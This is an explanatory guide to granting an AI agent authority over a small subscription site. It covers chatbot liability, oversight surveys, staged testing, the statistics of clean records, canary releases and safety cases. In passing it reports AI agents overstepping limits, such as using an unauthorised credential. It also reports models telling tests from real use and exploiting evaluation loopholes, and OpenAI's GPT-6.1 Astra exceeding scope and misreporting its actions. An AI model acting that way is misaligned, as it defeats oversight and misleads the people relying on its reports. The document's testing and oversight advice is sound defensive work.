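*Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise* recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt needed a flight after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him that he could book immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow bereavement refunds after booking. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 of the C$1,640.36 he had paid, plus interest and fees.

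Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed and found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of the site against another.

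The decision does not bind other courts, and the law differs between countries. But by its reasoning, a subscriber who acts on a refund promise from the example site's agent could hold the owner to it. If the agent promised all 2,000 subscribers a free month, honouring the promise would cost $20,000. A quick correction may reduce the cost, because people who read it in time have less reason to rely on the promise. Someone who used forged board minutes to get a price of zero would probably have a much weaker claim, since he knew the agent had no good reason to agree.

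The owner may be unable to recover the loss from the company that supplies the AI. According to the same French article, Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant describe it as for entertainment and leave the risk with the user. Terms for business products can differ, so she should read her own supplier's.

The law is less settled when the customer also uses an agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* describes a marketplace in which agents acting for 69 Anthropic employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought an employee a snowboard like the one he already had. Anthropic says the legal frameworks for such trade do not yet exist. Its opinion is not a court ruling, and merchants would be taking a risk if they assumed that deals between agents are not binding.

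In any dispute, the parties first have to establish what the agent said. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of his conversation. The owner should store every message her agent sends, and the prices and refund policy in force at the time, somewhere the agent can't edit them.

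## How much authority to grant, and on what evidence

An owner can set limits on prices, refunds and messages on the agent's first day, but she also has to decide when to loosen them. Most organisations that use agents have given them little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or on trial, 68% of the agents take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. One change to the example site takes about 50 steps, so an agent that makes 20 changes a day unsupervised has far more freedom than most agents in the survey.

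The survey also found that 74% of teams have people check whether an agent's work is correct. The paper's summary says these teams rely "primarily" on people, but respondents could name several methods, and 52% named a second AI model. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about checking. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Many respondents also probably came from the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates.

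In the interviews, teams describe how they get useful work from agents they don't fully trust. Some agents have read-only access. They investigate a fault and write a report, and an engineer makes the repair. Others can make changes, but only in an isolated copy of the system, where fixed rules check the result before it reaches production. One team put a simplified interface between the agent and the live system, and another gave the agent the same permissions as the user it was helping. Several teams released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there did less harm and an expert was nearby. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance.

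Whether these limits will last depends partly on why teams chose them. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, suggest that the limits reflect what agents can't yet do. The best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of their 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. If they are right, teams should loosen the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues think teams could still choose to keep people frequently involved. More worryingly, limits could loosen because reviewers can't keep up. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became rarer as the number of changes grew faster than the number of reviewers.

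### The rules Amazon adopted

The Stack points out that the peer-review rule Amazon adopted after the Kiro outage does not specify who counts as a peer or whether it covers access by an agent.

Under a stricter rule that Amazon's retail business added in March 2026, junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. The rule followed an outage of nearly six hours in which customers could not complete purchases, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Fortune (2026) reports that users filed more than 22,000 reports on the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents, and the rule does not prove that it did.

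Senior engineers probably know better than their juniors which services a change might break, but they need time to check. Techzine reports that Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January and that several engineers said they were handling more urgent incidents as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased disruptions. Jarmak cites a 2022 comparison of 41 government policies on human oversight, which concluded that people generally could not do the oversight the policies assigned to them.

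Developers' habits are another reason for doubt. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes a survey of 1,100 developers from January 2026, in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells software that checks code.

### Ranking powers by their worst outcome

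The owner of the example site could give her agent some powers long before others. It makes sense to start with the powers whose misuse would do the least damage at worst, however well the agent usually uses the others.

| Power | Worst outcome on the example site | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit help pages in a text-only editor | Subscribers follow wrong instructions until someone notices | Yes, in a minute |
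| Pay refunds of up to $10 each and $100 a day | The agent gives away $3,000 in a month | Rarely |
| Change prices and offers | 2,000 subscribers claim a free month, worth $20,000 | Not once customers have relied on the offer |
| Publish server code | The site charges every card twice, or shows private requests to strangers | Only in part |
| Delete data and its backups | The site loses its customer records, and perhaps the business with them | No |

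The agent gets authority over the help pages first only because their editor accepts nothing but text. If the agent publishes a new paragraph by releasing server code, a small edit could do as much damage as any other change to that code.

Jarmak recommends keeping a separate track record for each type of action, since hundreds of successful service restarts are not evidence that an agent can replace a password safely. In her own system, the agent may restart services without asking but must get confirmation every time it deletes a code branch. She would permanently require human approval for irreversible actions that could do wide damage, such as deleting backups, even if the agent had written good help pages for a year.

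### An assessment in five stages

For the remaining powers, the owner can move the agent through five stages, one power at a time:

| Stage | What she measures | What permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tasks on a copy of the site, in test mode | Whether every run ends in the right state, and any broken rules | All runs succeed, with no wrong charge or lost record | Mixed results, after which she keeps that type of task herself |
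| Injected faults on the copy | Final records, and whether the agent stays within its permissions | Correct records every time, and a question to her when it is blocked | One double charge, or one use of a key it was not given |
| Proposals that she approves | Approvals, corrections, rejections and later faults | 180 proposals without a serious correction | A correction that prevented a loss, which becomes a new repeated task |
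| Canary release | Failures on the old and new versions | No automatic stop during the trial | An automatic stop, after which the agent returns to proposals |
| Small live authority with caps | Ledger mismatches, complaints and reversed changes | A higher cap, chosen beforehand | An attempt to get round a cap, or a fault that nobody noticed for a day |

For the repeated tasks, she could take 30 jobs from recent months, including some unusual ones, and run each ten times, restoring the copy between runs. A program that the agent can't access then checks the database and the test payments. If all 300 runs succeed, she has good evidence that the agent fails fewer than 1% of runs on these 30 jobs. Her evidence about unfamiliar jobs is weaker because she has tested only 30 different ones, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

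The injected faults should include a charge that succeeds but whose reply is lost, a case that the fault test by Rabanser and colleagues left out. The owner can also send each payment message twice and cut the connection to the database halfway through a change. To test whether the agent stays within its permissions, she can let its password expire and leave another key in an unrelated file, much as PocketOS did by accident. The planted key should give no access and should alert her when the agent tries it. She should also count unnecessary questions, because an agent that stops at every obstacle would pass this test but be of little use.

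At the proposal stage, the agent prepares the work and the owner decides. For refunds, she can record her own decision before seeing the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't influence her. At six proposals a day, she can review 180 in a month.

Her approval rate alone would mislead her. In an example from Jarmak, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting its dates or the customer it concerns. The approval rate is 100%, yet every query would have been wrong without the reviewer. Jarmak therefore counts unchanged approvals separately, records what the reviewer changed, and includes rejected and expired proposals in the total. She quotes a practitioner who suggests widening an agent's authority when about 95% of its proposals are approved unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. At the example site, a 5% correction rate would mean that the agent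 got 30 changes a month wrong in some way.

The owner might start by letting the agent issue live refunds of up to $10 each and $20 a day. After a month, she could raise the daily cap to $100. She should continue to review a random sample. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed did this even when a second model was confident in the agent's answer. She should also write down in advance what would make her withdraw the authority, because a bad day is easy to explain away after three good weeks.

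### What a clean record proves

Suppose each change fails independently with probability p. The chance of n changes in a row without a fault is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for records of more than about 30 changes.

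| Clean changes in a row | Time on the example site | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Faults a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 day | 14% | 83 |
| 100 | 5 days | 3% | 18 |
| 600 | 30 days | 0.5% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 150 days | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| 30,000 | About 4 years | 0.01% | 0.06 |

A perfect first month therefore doesn't rule out an agent that averages three faults a month. To show a fault rate below 1 in 1,000, the agent needs 3,000 changes without a fault. If one fault occurs, the limit becomes about 4.7/n, so the owner has to wait for roughly 4,700 changes, or 237 days.

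Good agents can also fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the standard, would still have a 26% chance of at least one fault in 3,000 changes. An owner who dismissed agents after a single fault would therefore often dismiss one that meets the standard.

Even 150 days is optimistic, because it treats all changes as alike. If only one change a day touches payment code, 3,000 clean payment changes would take more than eight years. The evidence is weaker still if changes share causes of failure. If they come in batches of ten that succeed or fail together, 3,000 clean changes amount to 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

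A large company can collect this evidence much faster. Stripe's internal agents, whose work people review, could reach 3,000 changes in three weeks. The example site will rarely have enough changes of one kind to prove that an agent is safe with a serious power, so its owner has to rely more on repeated tests and caps. A refund cap of $20 a day, for example, limits her losses from the first day to at most $600 over 30 days, even if every refund is a mistake.

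### A canary release with 50 checkouts a day

In a canary release, the old and new versions of the site run side by side. The server chooses a version using the customer's account number, or a cookie for new visitors, so each person sees the same one on every visit. Both versions share a database, so any change to the data has to work with the old code too. Payment messages come from the processor, not the customer's browser, so the server has to pass each one to the version that took the order. Otherwise, the new checkout may seem to work only because the old code is delivering its purchases.

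Suppose 2% of checkouts normally fail and a change raises this to 4%. The number of checkouts needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 0.03 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 50 checkouts a day split evenly, the test takes about 46 days. The agent would make about 900 other changes in that time, so the owner couldn't tell which change caused the difference unless she held back every other change to the checkout.

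If only a tenth of customers were sent to the new version, the fault would cause about 11 extra failed checkouts during the test instead of 23. But the test would take 112 days.

Large faults are much easier to catch. Suppose the server switches everyone back to the old version if three of the day's 25 checkouts on the new version fail:

| True failure rate on the new version | Chance that the rule stops it on the first day |
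|---|---|
| 2%, the normal rate | 1.3% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 30% | 99% |

This rule suits a small site. It stops a badly broken checkout within a day but will usually miss a doubling of the failure rate. If the owner ran it for 46 days on a harmless change, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%, so she should decide beforehand how long each trial lasts.

She can make up for some of the missing traffic with a program that makes artificial purchases. It could make 1,140 test-mode purchases on each version in a few hours, with different plans, discount codes and failed cards. That would reveal faults that depend on the site's own code, but not a problem with a particular bank or an old phone, because the program would test only what someone thought to include. A trial of a few days, with real or artificial customers, also can't show what will happen at next month's renewals.

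### "It has worked so far, so grant it more"

It seems reasonable to judge an agent by its past work, as most people judge a new employee. Past work justifies granting authority only if future tasks resemble past ones, the agent stays the same, someone noticed any failures, and the owner can bear the worst possible loss.

New tasks can differ from old ones in ways that seem trivial to a person. In Ritchie and colleagues' simulated shop, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which was spelled as one word in the database. Three models searched for the name as the customer had typed it, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches. Months of correct answers about other brands would not have exposed this weakness. The owner can limit each grant of authority to the type of work in the agent's track record. For example,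 if the agent has earned the right to edit help pages, software should hold any request that touches another part of the site until she approves it.

Test results are weaker evidence than live ones if an agent can tell that it is in a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They are discussing safety tests of whole models, not agents on small websites, but a copy of a payment site also has obvious signs that it is a test, such as payment keys labelled as test keys and customers with invented names. An agent might have a good reason to behave differently there, since deleting a test database does no harm.

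The owner can make the copy more realistic by basing its requests on real ones, with personal details replaced, and by leaving words such as "test" out of the instructions. The payment keys will still show that it is a copy, so she should also compare the agent's behaviour there with its behaviour on the live site. If the agent edits unrelated files in 1% of tasks on the copy and 10% on the live site, she should discount its other test results too. The small live stage is useful for this comparison because the agent's actions can have real consequences there, while the caps limit the harm.

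Agents change more often than owners may realise. A track record applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools, as Jarmak points out, and changing any of them reopens the question of how reliable the agent is. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade had broken their agents. An owner who adopted GPT-5.2 and then GPT-5.5 as they came out would have changed models after about four months, before the first could complete its 150 days.

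The owner can postpone upgrades by naming an exact model version, as with the site's own AI calls. When she does upgrade, she can rerun the repeated tasks and injected faults overnight with little work. The new model should then spend a few weeks making proposals. If it passes all the tests that the old one passed, and the caps have not changed, she may reasonably let it through the later stages faster.

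A record may show no faults only because nobody looked for them. Reconciliation finds some silent faults, and the owner can plant others to estimate how many her checks miss. If her checks find 16 of 20 planted faults, they catch about 80%, and she needs 3,750 clean changes instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. She probably needs even more, because planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones. She should also wait at least one billing month before counting a change to the subscription code as clean.

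An agent's clean record is not a practical way to rule out rare disasters. Suppose each unsupervised change saves the owner ten minutes, worth $5, and losing all data and backups would cost her $100,000. She comes out ahead only if fewer than 1 change in 20,000 leads to such a loss. Showing that the rate is that low would take 60,000 changes without a loss, or more than eight years, and she would be running the risk the whole time. Separate backups and narrow credentials are a more practical way to limit the risk.

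With its premises corrected in this way, the argument supports letting an unchanged agent do somewhat more of the same kind of work, under a cap and with the owner still checking, but not moving it from refunds to payment code.

### Thresholds, safety cases and audits

Rabanser and colleagues recommend fixed minimum scores, with stricter ones for agents that work alone. In their examples, a customer-service agent has to reach set levels of consistency and predictability, and an agent that writes code has to meet stricter safety requirements for destructive operations. They don't propose numbers for either.

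The main advantage of a threshold is that the owner sets it before she sees the results. If she required zero double charges and the agent makes one, she can't easily persuade herself that it passed. But Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that organisations might treat a good score as sufficient. A score also leaves out the site around the agent, and an agent with the same score is much more dangerous if it can reach the backups.

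Strict thresholds are also hard to verify from a clean record alone, because the record has to be very long. The US aviation regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing by flight alone that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore also have to argue from the aircraft's design, for example by showing that no single fault can disable every control.

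A *safety case* is an argument of this kind in writing. It states that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. One for small refunds at the example site could fit on a page:

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot give away more than $100 a day | The owner tried a refund of $10.01 and an eleventh refund of $10, and the software held both | A change to the refund code or to the agent's credentials |
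| It seldom refunds the wrong person | Its decision matched hers in 180 cases | A new model or a new refund policy |
| She would notice if it did | Her weekly sample found 19 of 20 planted mistakes | Two weeks without a review |
| Customers can still get refunds it refuses | Refusals and requests older than two days go to her | An unanswered request that did not reach her |

To write this down, the owner has to consider the whole arrangement, and the last column shows when she should reconsider it. But she is judging her own argument, and she wants the agent to have the authority. A persuasive argument can rest on a false claim, particularly if she asks an AI model to write it.

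An outside auditor has less reason to want a particular answer and can test whether the limits work. Even careful operators need this check. Jarmak built a queue to hold certain actions until a person approved them, but an audit found ways around it. Some scripts continued when a component of the check was missing, so the system could report an approval step even when an action had bypassed it, a fault that averaging the agent's scores would not have revealed.

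Audits are expensive for a small business. At an assumed $1,000 a day, a five-day audit would cost the example site a quarter of its monthly revenue, and some of the findings would go out of date with the next model. For much less, an experienced developer could spend half a day testing for the worst outcomes by trying to exceed the refund cap, reach the live payment key and delete a table.

The three methods work best together. The safety case lists the claims that matter, thresholds set in advance how much evidence each one needs, and the outsider concentrates on claims that would have irreversible consequences if they were false. A threshold alone is enough for help pages.

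### OpenAI's test of GPT-6.1 Astra

An owner might hope that developers' pre-release tests make some of her own testing unnecessary. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

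Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, but that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within limits against pushing through obstacles. A site owner faces the same trade-off when her agent encounters an expired password. If the agent gives up, the fault on the site remains unfixed, but if it searches for another credential, it may do what the PocketOS agent did.

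The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, since shelving a flagship model is costly. It also shows that a newer, more capable model can be worse at what an unsupervised agent most needs, which is a strong reason to repeat the assessment after every upgrade. Both articles rely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, and neither gives a failure rate or an acceptable rate.

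Without those numbers, an owner can't use a pass to predict how the agent will behave on her own site. A model that exceeded its authority in 1 task in 1,000 might satisfy a developer, but at 600 changes a month it would exceed it about once every seven weeks. OpenAI also can't test limits that exist only on her site. Her rules determine whether the agent may issue a $12 refund, and the credentials she gives it determine whether a forbidden action succeeds. A model that can recognise a test may also do so in the developer's laboratory.

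The owner can't use a model that its developer withholds. A release is only evidence that the model is worth trying on a copy of her site, starting with the repeated tasks.
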